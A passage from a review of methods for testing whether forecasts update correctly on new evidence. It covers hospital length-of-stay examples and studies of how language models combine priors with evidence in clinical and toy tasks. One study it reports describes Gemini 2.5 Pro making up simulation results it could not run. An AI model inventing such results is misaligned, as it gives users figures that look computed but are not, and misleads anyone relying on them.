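Analysts can run the test without knowing how any stay ended, but it can miss a long delay. If the software leaves its forecast at 25% for three days and then raises it to 50% in one step, no earlier revision predicted the jump. Dovern and colleagues make this point about individual forecasters who update only occasionally. An average of several people's forecasts can still rise gradually as nurses hear about the pneumonia at different times, even if each nurse revises only once. Analysts should therefore test each forecaster separately as well as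 the average.

Tests that use hospital or nursing-home data need two precautions. Every forecast in the series must be about the same event, such as staying past day 20, because a forecast for "the next seven days" covers a different period each day. The analyst must also include the final revision to each patient's forecast, made when the patient leaves. If patients leave at a constant rate of 0.125 a day, a perfect forecast of staying past day 20 rises from 25% on day 9 to 29% on day 10 and 32% on day 11 for anyone still there, and falls to 0% for anyone who has gone home. An analyst who drops the patients who went home will see only upward revisions and wrongly conclude that the software reacts too slowly.

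### Do the revisions go far enough?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced a related test that compares forecast errors with revisions. Applied to individual patients, it is

outcome − pₜ = a + b·(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) + error

If b is positive, outcomes tend to land further in the direction of the revision, so the forecast underreacted. If b is negative, it overreacted.

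Suppose the software raises the forecast for pneumonia patients from 25% to 35% and lowers it to 24% for everyone else. Half of the pneumonia patients stay past day 20, so the 10-point revision leaves a 15-point error, and b is 15/10, or 1.5. The correct revision is (1 + b) times the actual one, or 25 points. If the software had moved the pneumonia patients to 70% and the others to 20.5%, b would be −20/45, or about −0.44.

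A single slope for all revisions can hide two opposite errors. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and software could do the same. Suppose a program adds 10 points after any bad news, when it should add 25 after pneumonia and only 4 after a bad night's sleep. If five patients sleep badly for every two who get pneumonia, the 6-point overreactions cancel the 15-point underreactions, so the average error after a 10-point revision is zero, and so is b. Running the regression separately for each type of event avoids this.

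### Does movement match the fall in uncertainty?

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting more certain. They measure both quantities:

movement = sum of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster uses evidence correctly, the expected movement in the forecast, measured as the squared change, equals the expected fall in uncertainty. On day 9, correct updating moves pneumonia patients from 25% to 50% and the others to 22.5%. Movement averages 0.0062, and average uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.1875 to 0.1813. No uncertainty remains by the end of the stay, so total movement, including the last step to 0% or 100%, should average 0.1875 per patient.

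The test is good at detecting forecasts that jump around for no reason. For example, if a model runs 100 simulations per forecast, chance variation around a 25% risk would add about 0.0375 to the total movement over ten revisions, making it 20% too high.

Augenblick and Rabin found the same 20% excess movement among 3,408 volunteers who forecast world events. An algorithm's predictions of baseball winners moved about 7% too little. They suggest a possible reason, which is that an algorithm may use information at one moment and no longer use it later. A length-of-stay model could have the same problem if its only pneumonia input covered the past three days.

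The test works for probabilities but not for a forecast that gives only a number of days. A swing between 17 and 30 days may or may not be too large, depending on how uncertain the length of stay is, so the analyst would also need the model's estimate of that uncertainty.

### Evidence the forecast never used

A calibrated forecast that stays at 25% until the patient's outcome is clear passes the movement test. For a quarter of patients the last step is 75 points, and for the rest it is 25 points:

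0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

A forecaster who stays at an accurate population average until the outcome is known passes the test, because the average squared movement in the forecasts equals the initial uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that the test can't distinguish a forecaster who ignores a piece of evidence from one who never received it. This is reasonable in some situations, since forecasters can't be blamed for missing evidence they couldn't see. But the test therefore can't detect the failure that matters most here, which is ignoring available evidence about the case.

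The other two tests don't help either, because a static forecast has no revisions before the outcome to correlate with one another or with its errors.

As Augenblick and Rabin explain, tests of this family differ mainly in what they use to predict the next revision. Nordhaus's test uses the previous revision, and theirs uses how far the forecast is from 50%. Both come from the forecast's own history, which doesn't reflect a pneumonia that the software ignored. Testing the average error after pneumonia works because it uses information from the patient's chart. For patients with pneumonia, the static forecast rises by an average of 25 points in its last step, which anyone who had read the chart could have predicted.

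Even when the software takes the pneumonia into account, the movement test is a weak way to detect underreaction to a rare event. Moving the forecasts for pneumonia patients to 35% instead of 50% reduces total movement by less than 2%. An analyst would need about 41,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. Comparing the 35% forecasts with what happened to the pneumonia patients gives the same chance of detecting the underreaction with about 900 patients.

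The event test is also limited, because it can check only recorded events. If staff never charted a patient's pneumonia, that patient goes in the wrong group, and the forecast looks better than it was.

### Published audits

The closest published audit of individual forecasts after an event partway through a case is *Validation of death prediction after breast cancer relapses using joint models* (2015). Mauguen, Rachet and colleagues built a model from 1,067 French patients and tested it on 1,196 patients in England and 31,075 in the Netherlands. They used the same model to forecast each patient's risk of death with and without her history of relapses, so any difference between the two forecasts comes from the evidence about relapses.

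Taking relapses into account reduced the prediction error, and the forecasts were well calibrated even though the patients came from different countries and periods. A simpler landmark model did about as well as the joint model. The overall error probably understates how much the update improved forecasts for women who had relapsed, since 75% of the English patients and 88% of the Dutch ones had no recorded relapse. The English relapses are less certain because the registry had not collected them and an algorithm inferred them from treatment records.

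No published audit seems to have made the same comparison for length-of-stay forecasts after a complication. Hill and colleagues came fairly close. For patients who had caught an infection in the hospital by day 3, their most flexible model predicted an average of 13.6 more days there, which matched the records, while a model with constant rates was far off. But they compared group averages, not forecasts for individuals, and they had used the same records to build the models.

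*Optimizing intensive care capacity using individual length-of-stay prediction models* tested individual forecasts made after three days in intensive care. Among 46 new patients, 10 stayed longer than predicted. Forecasting the average remaining stay for everyone underestimated those 10 stays by a total of 220 days, while the individual forecasts underestimated them by 155. For the other 36 patients, the total overestimate rose from 213 days with the average to 236 with the individual forecasts. The combined error therefore fell by about 10%, but 46 patients are too few to examine any one complication.

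*A predictive model for the early identification of patients at risk* describes a model that forecasts, on day 5 of intensive care, how much longer a patient will stay. The model does not use data on infections caught in the hospital. Its worst errors occurred when it forecast two more days or less and the patient stayed longer. The paper suggests that complications on days 6 to 8 might explain these errors, or that hospitals may have delayed discharges to avoid moving patients at night or on weekends. Scoring the forecasts separately for patients with and without complications would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

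## Testing updating by changing the evidence: language models and patient risk

Replaying past stays works only for events that enough past patients had. To test a rarer event, an analyst can copy a patient's record, add the event to the copy and compare the two forecasts. The records are otherwise identical, so the added event must have caused any difference. This test requires no data on patients' outcomes and works even when the supplier keeps the model secret. It is especially easy with language models, because their input is text that anyone can edit.

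### Changing one thing at a time

| Change to the record | What a correct forecast does |
|---|---|
| Add a worsening or an improving event | Moves in that direction, as far as the likelihood ratio implies |
| Make the event milder or more severe | Moves further for the more severe version |
| Repeat an old finding or add an irrelevant one | Stays the same |
| List the same dated findings in a different order | Ends at the same figure |
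| Keep the evidence and change only the earlier forecast | Stays the same, if the record already contains everything behind the earlier forecast |

The order test applies only to the final forecast. In the nursing facility's records, learning about pneumonia first moves the forecast of a stay past day 20 from 25% to 50%, and low oxygen then moves it to 60%. Learning about low oxygen first moves it to 45%, and pneumonia then moves it to the same 60%. The analyst has to keep each finding's date when shuffling the order, because a normal oxygen reading suggests recovery if it came after the pneumonia but not if it came the day before.

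Edits can also create combinations of findings that are uncommon in real patients. Suppose the analyst adds a pneumonia diagnosis to the record of a patient with normal oxygen and expects the forecast chance of a stay past day 20 to rise to 50%. That is the average for all pneumonia patients, more than half of whom had low oxygen. Of the 40 with normal oxygen, only 15 stayed past day 20. The correct forecast for the edited record is therefore about 38%, up from 22% for patients with neither problem. Software that moved to 50% would seem to pass the test but would have raised its forecast too far.

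Without such figures, an analyst can check whether a revision goes in the right direction but not whether it is the right size. Checking the size requires either records of past patients or artificial problems with exact answers.

### When a model sees its own earlier estimate

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, ran most of these tests on forecasts of patient risk. They paired each of 1,000 intensive-care patients who later needed a ventilator with one who did not, matching on sex, approximate age and type of unit. At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, the main model, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, estimated each patient's chance of needing a ventilator in the next 24 hours. Excluding times after ventilation began left 6,580 snapshots.

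The model made two forecasts for each snapshot, one from the current record alone and one with its own previous assessment added. A patient's first snapshot has no previous assessment, so only later snapshots can be compared, which leaves 4,580 comparisons. Adding the previous assessment increased the error in 46% of them, reduced it in 30% and made no difference in the rest. It also raised the forecasts by 9.5 percentage points on average.

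Comparing 46% with 30% probably overstates the harm. The error here is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 0% or 100%. Suppose a model correctly raises its forecast from 10% to 30% for a group of patients whose true risk is 30%. The error still increases for the 70% who never have the outcome. In this study, at least half of the snapshots were not followed by ventilation within 24 hours, so a general rise in the forecasts would tend to increase the error more often than reduce it. The Brier score, which improves when forecasts are correctly adjusted, rose only from 0.281 to 0.284.

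A more basic problem is that Qwen3-8B could hardly do the task. Its AUROC was 0.545 without the earlier assessment and 0.541 with it, barely better than chance. Forecasting 50% for every patient would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than the model scored with or without the assessment. The matching made the task harder by removing age, sex and type of unit as clues, but the model still had each patient's breathing rate, oxygen levels and blood tests.

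The pattern recurred when Zeng and Zhang built a second group of 2,000 patients and asked about vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. The earlier assessment increased the error in 47% of comparisons and reduced it in 29%. Forecasts rose by 10 points. The model ranked patients slightly better, with AUROC rising from 0.574 to 0.582, but its average error grew.

They also repeated the ventilator comparison with seven other open models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. Average error rose in all eight models, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Qwen3-8B was the worst affected, which matters because the remaining experiments used only that model. Larger versions did better in the Qwen and Mistral families but not in MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine.

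### Worsening and improving evidence

In the next experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's previous state and the model's previous assessment fixed and invented the new evidence. They changed three measurements together, in either direction and at three strengths.

| Strength | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow | Forecast after worsening | Forecast after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
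| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 L/min | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 L/min | +31 points | −19 points |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 L/min | +45 points | −26 points |

The model raised its forecast after worsening evidence at least 97% of the time and lowered it after improving evidence at least 87% of the time. Stronger evidence nearly always produced a revision at least as large as weaker evidence did. When the new information only restated the old measurements, the forecast stayed exactly the same in 97% of cases. It never changed when the only new information was that no new measurements were available.

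However, the revisions were much larger after worsening evidence than after improving evidence. Zeng and Zhang warn that such a model could be slow to lower a high forecast as a patient recovers. To check whether the difference arose only because low forecasts have more room to rise than to fall, they divided each revision by the room available. The difference then reversed slightly for subtle evidence but remained for moderate and strong evidence.

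But some of the asymmetry may be correct, because equal changes in measurements are not equally strong evidence. For a patient with 16 breaths a minute, 97% oxygen saturation and no supplemental oxygen, the strong worsening would raise the NEWS2 score from 0 to 8, which calls for an emergency team. No improvement could lower the score below 0, and the experiment kept values within physiological limits, which would have blocked most of the improvement anyway. The gap between the responses to worsening and improvement was by far the largest among patients with the lowest earlier forecasts, who probably had the least room to improve.

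A fairer test would use changes in the evidence with reciprocal likelihood ratios, such as 3 and 1/3, and measure revisions in log odds. A correct revision then equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the two revisions should be the same size. They usually differ in percentage points. From a forecast of 20%, a likelihood ratio of 3 adds 23 points and a ratio of 1/3 removes 12. Dividing each revision by the largest possible revision in its direction doesn't fix this, because the results are 29% for the increase and 62% for the decrease.

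### How much an earlier forecast should count

Zeng and Zhang also kept the patient's record fixed and changed only the risk the model had supposedly estimated last time. Raising that figure from 10% to 90% raised the new forecast by an average of 26 percentage points, and by 24 points in the vasopressor group. Each additional 10 points in the old figure added about 3 points to the new one, roughly as if the model had given the old figure 30% of the weight and the record 70%.

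Suppose a model with the same habit would forecast a 50% chance of a stay past day 20 after reading about a patient's pneumonia. If the facility also showed it the old forecast of 25%, the model would forecast 42.5%.

Whether a 30% weight on the earlier forecast is too much depends on what information that forecast adds. A nurse who put the risk at 90% after watching a patient struggle to breathe may know something that isn't in the measurements, so a model should give that estimate weight. An earlier forecast by the same model, based on measurements still in the record, adds no information. Giving it weight counts the same evidence twice, as would raising the odds again every morning for the same pneumonia.

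The experiment was close to this second situation. Each record summarized the previous 24 hours, which covered the patient's whole time in intensive care. The supplied assessment contained a number but no reasons. The assessment could have added a little information about the trend, because the record gave only the latest, highest, lowest and median values. Even so, the right weight for it was probably near zero, especially as the model's real forecasts were so poor.

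Zeng and Zhang report that the average error was 0.262 higher with misleading priors than with helpful ones. They called a prior of 90% helpful if the patient went on to need a ventilator and misleading if not, and did the reverse for a prior of 10%. Under these definitions, the difference in error must equal the 26-point shift they had already measured, so it isn't additional evidence of harm.

With a pull of this size, an error would also fade quickly if only the forecast number carried over. A forecast that was 40 points too high would make the next one 12 points too high and the one after that about 4. Errors could last longer in practice, because the model's earlier reasons normally carry over too.

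A facility can estimate the proper weight from past patients. It would record the model's forecast from the current record alone, add the earlier forecast as a second input, and fit a logistic regression to the outcomes:

log odds of outcome = a + b × (log odds of current forecast) + c × (log odds of earlier forecast)

If c is close to zero, the earlier forecast adds nothing and the facility should leave it out. If c is clearly positive, the earlier forecast contains information that the model doesn't extract from the record.

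### Attempts to reduce the dependence

Warning the model to be careful did not make its forecasts more accurate. Zeng and Zhang tried one prompt that told the model to assess the current evidence before looking at its earlier assessment, and another that warned the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date. Both reduced the pull toward the old forecast by just over 1 point. The first prompt did not significantly change the average error, while the second increased it by 0.4 points. The second also raised by 4 points the share of forecasts that the earlier assessment made worse.

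They then tried a rule that checks the evidence by counting each of seven breathing measurements as worse, better or unchanged since the last snapshot. If the earlier assessment had raised the forecast, the rule keeps it raised when "worse" outnumbers "better" by at least two. It keeps a lowered forecast when "better" leads by the same margin. Otherwise it uses the forecast made from the current record alone.

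Of the forecasts that the rule kept and whose error changed, 47% became less accurate, compared with 60% without the rule. Keeping the same number of revised forecasts at random left the figure at about 60%, so the rule does select better revisions. But it kept only 5.6% of forecasts, and even those were no more accurate on average than forecasts from the record alone. A hospital using this model would do just as well to leave out the earlier assessment, which would also be simpler.

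These results may not apply to stronger models, because all eight models tested were small by current standards and Qwen3-8B ran with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The patient records all came from one hospital, and the models received structured data but no doctors' notes or scans.

### Pairs of real patients

In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of real patients from the same hospital's records instead of artificially editing records. In one task, two patients have similar measurements but only one has a particular diagnosis, and the model has to say whether each patient has it. GPT-4o was right about 68% of the patients but got both patients right in only 37% of the pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 58% and 20%. Tossing a coin for each patient would get 25% of the pairs right.

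Scoring by pair shows when a model ignores the difference between two patients. If it gives both the same answer, it gets half of the patients right but none of the pairs, much as a static forecast can look accurate overall while missing every case of pneumonia. In the reverse task, both patients had the diagnosis but their measurements differed greatly. None of the 13 models reached 53% accuracy on this task, mainly because they too often answered that the patient didn't have the disease.

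Some pairs may have been impossible to get right. The models had data from only the first 24 hours in intensive care, while the diagnosis codes covered the whole stay and could include an illness that began later.

### Script concordance tests

Medical educators have long used script concordance tests to measure how doctors respond to new information. The doctor reads about a patient and a suggested diagnosis or treatment, then gets one new finding and rates whether it makes the suggestion more or less likely. The scale runs from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). For example, the doctor might rate how a clear chest X-ray affects the likelihood of suspected pneumonia in a nursing-facility patient who has become confused.

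Because such questions often have no single right answer, the score depends on a panel of experienced doctors:

credit = panel members who chose this answer / panel members who chose the most popular answer

If six of ten doctors chose −1, three chose −2 and one chose 0, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. A doctor who answers like a randomly chosen member of this panel would average 77%, so we shouldn't expect experts to score 100%. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reported average scores of 52 for medical students, 71 for trainee specialists and 77 for specialists.

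In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten language models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists the main scores as 67.8% for OpenAI's o3, 63.9% for GPT-4o, 58.2% for o1-preview, 55.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 52.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. The comparison group included 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

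The models chose extreme answers too often and had trouble recognizing when a finding should change nothing. Qwen3-8B was steady in the control tests, but those were much easier because a model can recognize a repeated measurement by comparing numbers. Recognizing that a new finding is irrelevant takes medical judgment.

More reasoning did not reliably help. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, noted that o1-preview, which reasons step by step before answering, did worse than GPT-4o, although o1-preview usually does better on other medical tests. o3, also a reasoning model, later did well, which suggests that reasoning itself isn't the problem.

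A model's agreement with a panel of doctors doesn't measure whether it updates correctly. If the doctors underreact to strong evidence, as people did in the card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues, a model that updates by the right amount loses points. The scale also isn't tied to probabilities, so a model and a doctor could both move from 25% to 50%, but one could rate the change +1 and the other +2.

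*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) shows how much the choice of experts can matter. Senior physicians rediagnosed the 20 cases in which the models and the expert panels disagreed most. Nine of the ten models did better than the panels when judged against the senior physicians' diagnoses. Choosing the cases with the most disagreement probably exaggerates the panels' weakness, because panel mistakes are a common cause of disagreement.

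The models in the *NEJM AI* study are also now old. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included the public script concordance questions in a set of medical tests for 61 models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1 led the main ranking. But the ranking combines 19 tests, including exam questions and medical arithmetic, so a high rank is weak evidence that a model updates well.

### Cases that unfold step by step

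Other studies reveal a whole case gradually. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study that gave 21 models 29 cases in stages. The models included GPT-5 and Grok 4, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses. A correct final answer may therefore reveal little about the earlier judgments, because the last test result can settle the case by itself. The 80% figure depends on how strictly medical students graded the lists.

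Results from real emergency cases are more encouraging. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) discusses a study in which physicians, GPT-4 and o1 models all became more accurate as they received more information.

Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had six models gather information about each case themselves, as a student does in an oral exam. Each model questioned and examined a simulated patient, gave a provisional diagnosis, ordered tests and then gave a final diagnosis. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 17% of cases before the tests and 35% after them. When it received the complete case at once, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 69%.

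The models often never requested the information they needed, so they could not update on it, and the gap between 35% and 69% is therefore mostly not a failure to update. Chiu and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures, and it attributed 291 of them to stopping too early and 348 to considering the wrong diagnoses.

They also describe the models as fixated on their first ideas, but the averages don't clearly support this. Between the two stages, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped about three diagnoses, added two and kept fewer than one. Grok 3 Mini fits the description better because it kept 2.7 and dropped 1.6.

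The models tended to become more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether or not those diagnoses were correct, and this is better evidence of poor updating. Some increase is reasonable, because a diagnosis that several tests have failed to rule out has usually become more likely. But the increases in confidence had little relation to whether accuracy improved.

### A rubric for judging written answers

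Many language models give their reasoning in words without a probability. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, offer a five-point scale for judging how such an answer responds to new evidence:

- **1:** The answer ignores important new evidence or moves in the wrong direction.
- **2:** It recognizes that the evidence matters but substantially overreacts or underreacts.
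- **3:** It moves in the right direction but doesn't properly account for the strength of the evidence or how likely the diagnosis was beforehand.
- **4:** It revises appropriately, with only minor errors in the amount.
- **5:** It combines the earlier likelihood with the new evidence in proportion, without neglecting base rates or counting related findings twice.

Raters use the scale only when information arrives in stages, because a model that gets everything at once has no earlier forecast to revise. A forecast that stayed at 25% after the model learned of the pneumonia would score 1, and one that moved to 35% would probably score 2. If the patient also had low oxygen, the correct forecast would be 60%, and a forecast of 71% would lose marks for counting the same illness twice.

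Those judgments are easy here because the nursing facility's records supply the right answers. In a real case, two doctors may disagree about whether a revision was substantially too small or only slightly imprecise. Jiang and colleagues require clinicians to agree on reference criteria for each case, but have not yet tested whether different raters score the same answer alike.

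## How well language models combine a prior with evidence, and what improves it

A researcher can test how a language model updates by giving it a problem with one correct answer, so that raters don't have to judge the right revision. The researcher states the prior and the likelihood of every possible finding, calculates the posterior with Bayes' rule and compares it with the model's answer. The model has all the information it needs, so any error must come from how it combines the prior with the evidence.

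Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models two tasks of this kind. In one, the model has to identify an unknown protein in an invented world that has eight kinds of protein. The prompt gives each kind's prior probability and range of possible properties, along with the results of up to six measurements. The names are fictional, so the model can't rely on what it has read about real proteins.

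In the other task, twenty questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody can list the true likelihood of every answer for every animal, so Filbry and colleagues used the model's own estimates and checked whether its forecasts followed from them. Unlike the protein task, which tests whether a model's forecasts are right, this task therefore tests whether they are consistent with the model's own estimates.

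All five models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did badly on both tasks. In one small protein problem, a measurement favored one of the two remaining candidates by a likelihood ratio of about 29. The candidates started at even odds, so the forecast should have been 97%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64% without reasoning, as though the ratio were 1.8, and 97% with reasoning turned on.

Reasoning helped nearly as much across the full set of problems. Gemma 4 31B matched an exact Bayesian program on the protein task, and in the game of twenty questions its updates stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions. The remaining errors in the protein task were arithmetic slips or cases where the model used up its reasoning budget before finishing. The models also often wrote thousands of words rechecking an answer that was already correct.

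### Harder problems need code

In a harder version of the protein task, each measurement depends on several hidden properties at once. To find the likelihood of a result, the model has to average over every combination of properties the protein might have:

p(result | protein) = ∫ p(result | properties) × p(properties | protein) d(properties)

This integral has no exact formula, but a short program can approximate it by simulating many proteins of each kind. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem with four candidate proteins and two measurements.

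| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

With reasoning only, Gemini set up the problem correctly and chose to use simulation. It couldn't run one, so it made up the results. When the instructions ruled out simulation, it reasoned from average properties and assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance. Later evidence could not correct this error, because no likelihood ratio can raise a probability of zero. With access to code, Gemini wrote a correct program that simulated a million proteins of each kind.

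Not every model makes up results. Gemma 4 31B immediately did a rough calculation when given the same kind of problem without code.

### Two forecasts of 50% can deserve different revisions

The protein task supplies the prior as a list of probabilities. In practice, a prior often comes from past cases, and the number of cases matters. Suppose one nursing facility has had 4 patients with pneumonia by day 9, of whom 2 stayed past day 20, while another has had 90, of whom 45 did. Both forecast a 50% chance for the next such patient. Each facility then has ten more of these patients, and eight of the ten stay past day 20. If every rate seemed equally likely before any patients arrived, the forecast after k long stays among n patients is

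(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The first facility's forecast rises to 11/16, or 69%. The second facility's rises only to 54/102, or 53%.

Prior strength is the number of observations a forecast is worth. It affects how far the forecast should move on new evidence about the rate itself, such as more patients' outcomes, but not how far a finding about one patient should move that patient's forecast. For example, a likelihood ratio of 3 moves a 50% forecast to 75%, whether the forecast is based on 4 past patients or 90.

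Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured prior strength in nine open models using coin tosses. Each model received either a list of 64 tosses or a summary of how many were heads and tails. It then received 16 new tosses and gave a new forecast. Across many such problems, they fitted

forecast = c + a × (share of heads in old tosses) + S × (share of heads in new tosses)

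prior strength = 16 × a / S

A model that counts every toss equally has an a four times as large as S, so it gives the 64 old tosses the weight of 64 tosses. Without reasoning, the nine models weighted the old tosses as if there were between 20 and 53 of them when given the list, and between 9 and 151 when given the summary.

If half of the old tosses and 12 of the 16 new ones were heads, the forecast should rise from 50% to about 55%. A model that counts the old tosses as only 9 would raise it to 66%, and one that counts them as 151 would raise it to just 52%. The models could therefore agree on the current forecast and still respond very differently to the same new evidence.

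Larger models did no better. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, gave the summary the weight of 9 tosses when asked how many of the next 100 would be heads, but 25 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss. A correct forecaster would base both answers on the same 64 tosses.

Li and colleagues tested three open models with reasoning, which nearly eliminated the problem. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. As a result, the 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were presented as a list or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms about the right weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

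Li and colleagues suggest that the open models reconstruct the count of the evidence each time from the text they are given, rather than keeping a running count. If so, software that condenses a long patient record into "50% chance of a long stay" removes information the model needs. The summary should include the counts, and the model should work from them explicitly.

### Errors in opposite directions

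Some studies find that models almost abandon their priors. AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for surprising patterns in datasets, estimates a language model's belief by asking it many times whether a claim is true and counting how often it agrees. A February 2026 addition to *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o started with a 96% belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. Its belief fell to 51% after it received 25 facts supporting the claim and 25 against it. AutoDiscovery's explicit updating method gave 74%.

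GPT-4o probably updated too far when it went from 96% to 51%, but the method's answer of 74% isn't right either. The method pools equal numbers of yes-or-no answers from before and after the evidence, so it averages the two percentages. The number of times a model is asked a question doesn't measure how much evidence supports its answer. If the 50 facts were balanced, with a combined likelihood ratio of 1, Bayes' rule would leave the belief at 96%. A lower figure would be right if 25 contrary facts are harder to find when the claim is true than when it is false. Agarwal and colleagues tested only this claim.

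Overreaction also appears with real scientific evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses a test built from 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug reduces a gene's activity in a particular cancer cell line. The model sees related findings one at a time and gives a new probability after each. Nobody knows the true likelihoods, so the researchers compared the size of each update with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported.

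Every model tested updated too much on average. The worst, a version of Qwen3 answering without reasoning, made updates about eight times too large on the log-odds scale. When it multiplied the odds by 10, multiplying them by only about 1.35 would have fit the outcomes.

Judged by biologists' rankings, all the models also gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way as the drug in question. Most gave too much weight to broad summaries that were only indirectly relevant.

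The table compares these results. The coin figures come from applying the measured prior strengths to the 64 old and 16 new tosses above.

| Source | Model | Justified change | Model's change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filbry and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | Odds × 29 | Odds × 1.8 | Too small |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 50% to 55% | 50% to 52% | Too small |
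| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B, no reasoning | 50% to 55% | 50% to 66% | Too large |
| Igoe and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | Odds × 1.35 | Odds × 10 | Too large |
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-4o | Little or none, if the facts are balanced | 96% to 51% | Too large |

Differences between models account for some of the disagreement. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-397B, for example, erred in opposite directions on the same coin question. The strength of the evidence may matter too. The protein measurement was strong and moved the forecast too little, while most of the biological findings were weak and moved it too much. People showed the same pattern in the card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues. That explanation is only a guess, because the protein study and the study of biological findings used different models and very different evidence.

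Where the prior comes from probably matters more. GPT-4o's 96% came from its general knowledge, and the researchers then put the new facts in the prompt and asked for its belief again. In Zeng and Zhang's intensive-care study, the prompt contained the model's earlier estimate, which pulled the new forecast toward it even though the estimate added almost nothing to the record. Both results fit the idea that models rely on what is in the prompt and give too little weight to anything else.

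How a researcher asks for a probability can also create errors. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events and checked whether the answers could all be true together. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent for almost every model and rule they tested. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of sets and Gemma 4 31B in 1 of 30. A facility that asks for the chance of leaving by day 20 in one chat and the chance of staying longer in another may get figures that don't add up to 100%.

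Telling a model to follow Bayes' rule may not make it do so. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical London criminal trials in different orders. Models convicted more often when the evidence favoring the prosecution came first, even when the prompt told them to update like a Bayesian.

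### Training on a Bayesian model's answers

One remedy is to train a model on examples of correct updating. Qiu and colleagues did this in a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, using a task in which an assistant recommends flights to a user. In each of five rounds, the assistant picks one of three flights and then learns which the user preferred. It must work out from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time.

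One copy of Gemma 2 9B was fine-tuned on the flight recommendations of an exact Bayesian program, and another on the flights the user actually preferred. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) retested these models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. The copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the user's choices. The original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

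Correct answers make worse training material than a Bayesian program's best guesses because, in the early rounds, the user's true choice depends on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed. The model therefore learns from answers it had no way to work out, while the program's guesses depend only on what the assistant has seen. However, the comparison measures agreement with the Bayesian program, which favors the copy trained to match its guesses.

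Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and fed them into the exact Bayesian calculation. This raised agreement by 2 percentage points for the copy trained on Bayesian answers and by 9 points for the other copy. The other copy therefore had useful information about the user that its recommendations didn't fully reflect. Its beliefs were also less accurate than those of the copy trained on Bayesian answers.

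Cheng and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers instead of supplying answers to copy. The closer a model's stated belief came to the one an equation prescribed, the higher the reward. Some equations described Bayesian updating and others described how biased people update, because the aim was to simulate both. For three small models, training reduced the average error by 26.5% on equations with settings outside the training range, leaving errors of 17 to 23 percentage points. The prescribed beliefs also relied on another language model's estimates of how strong each piece of evidence was.

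### Training on outcomes
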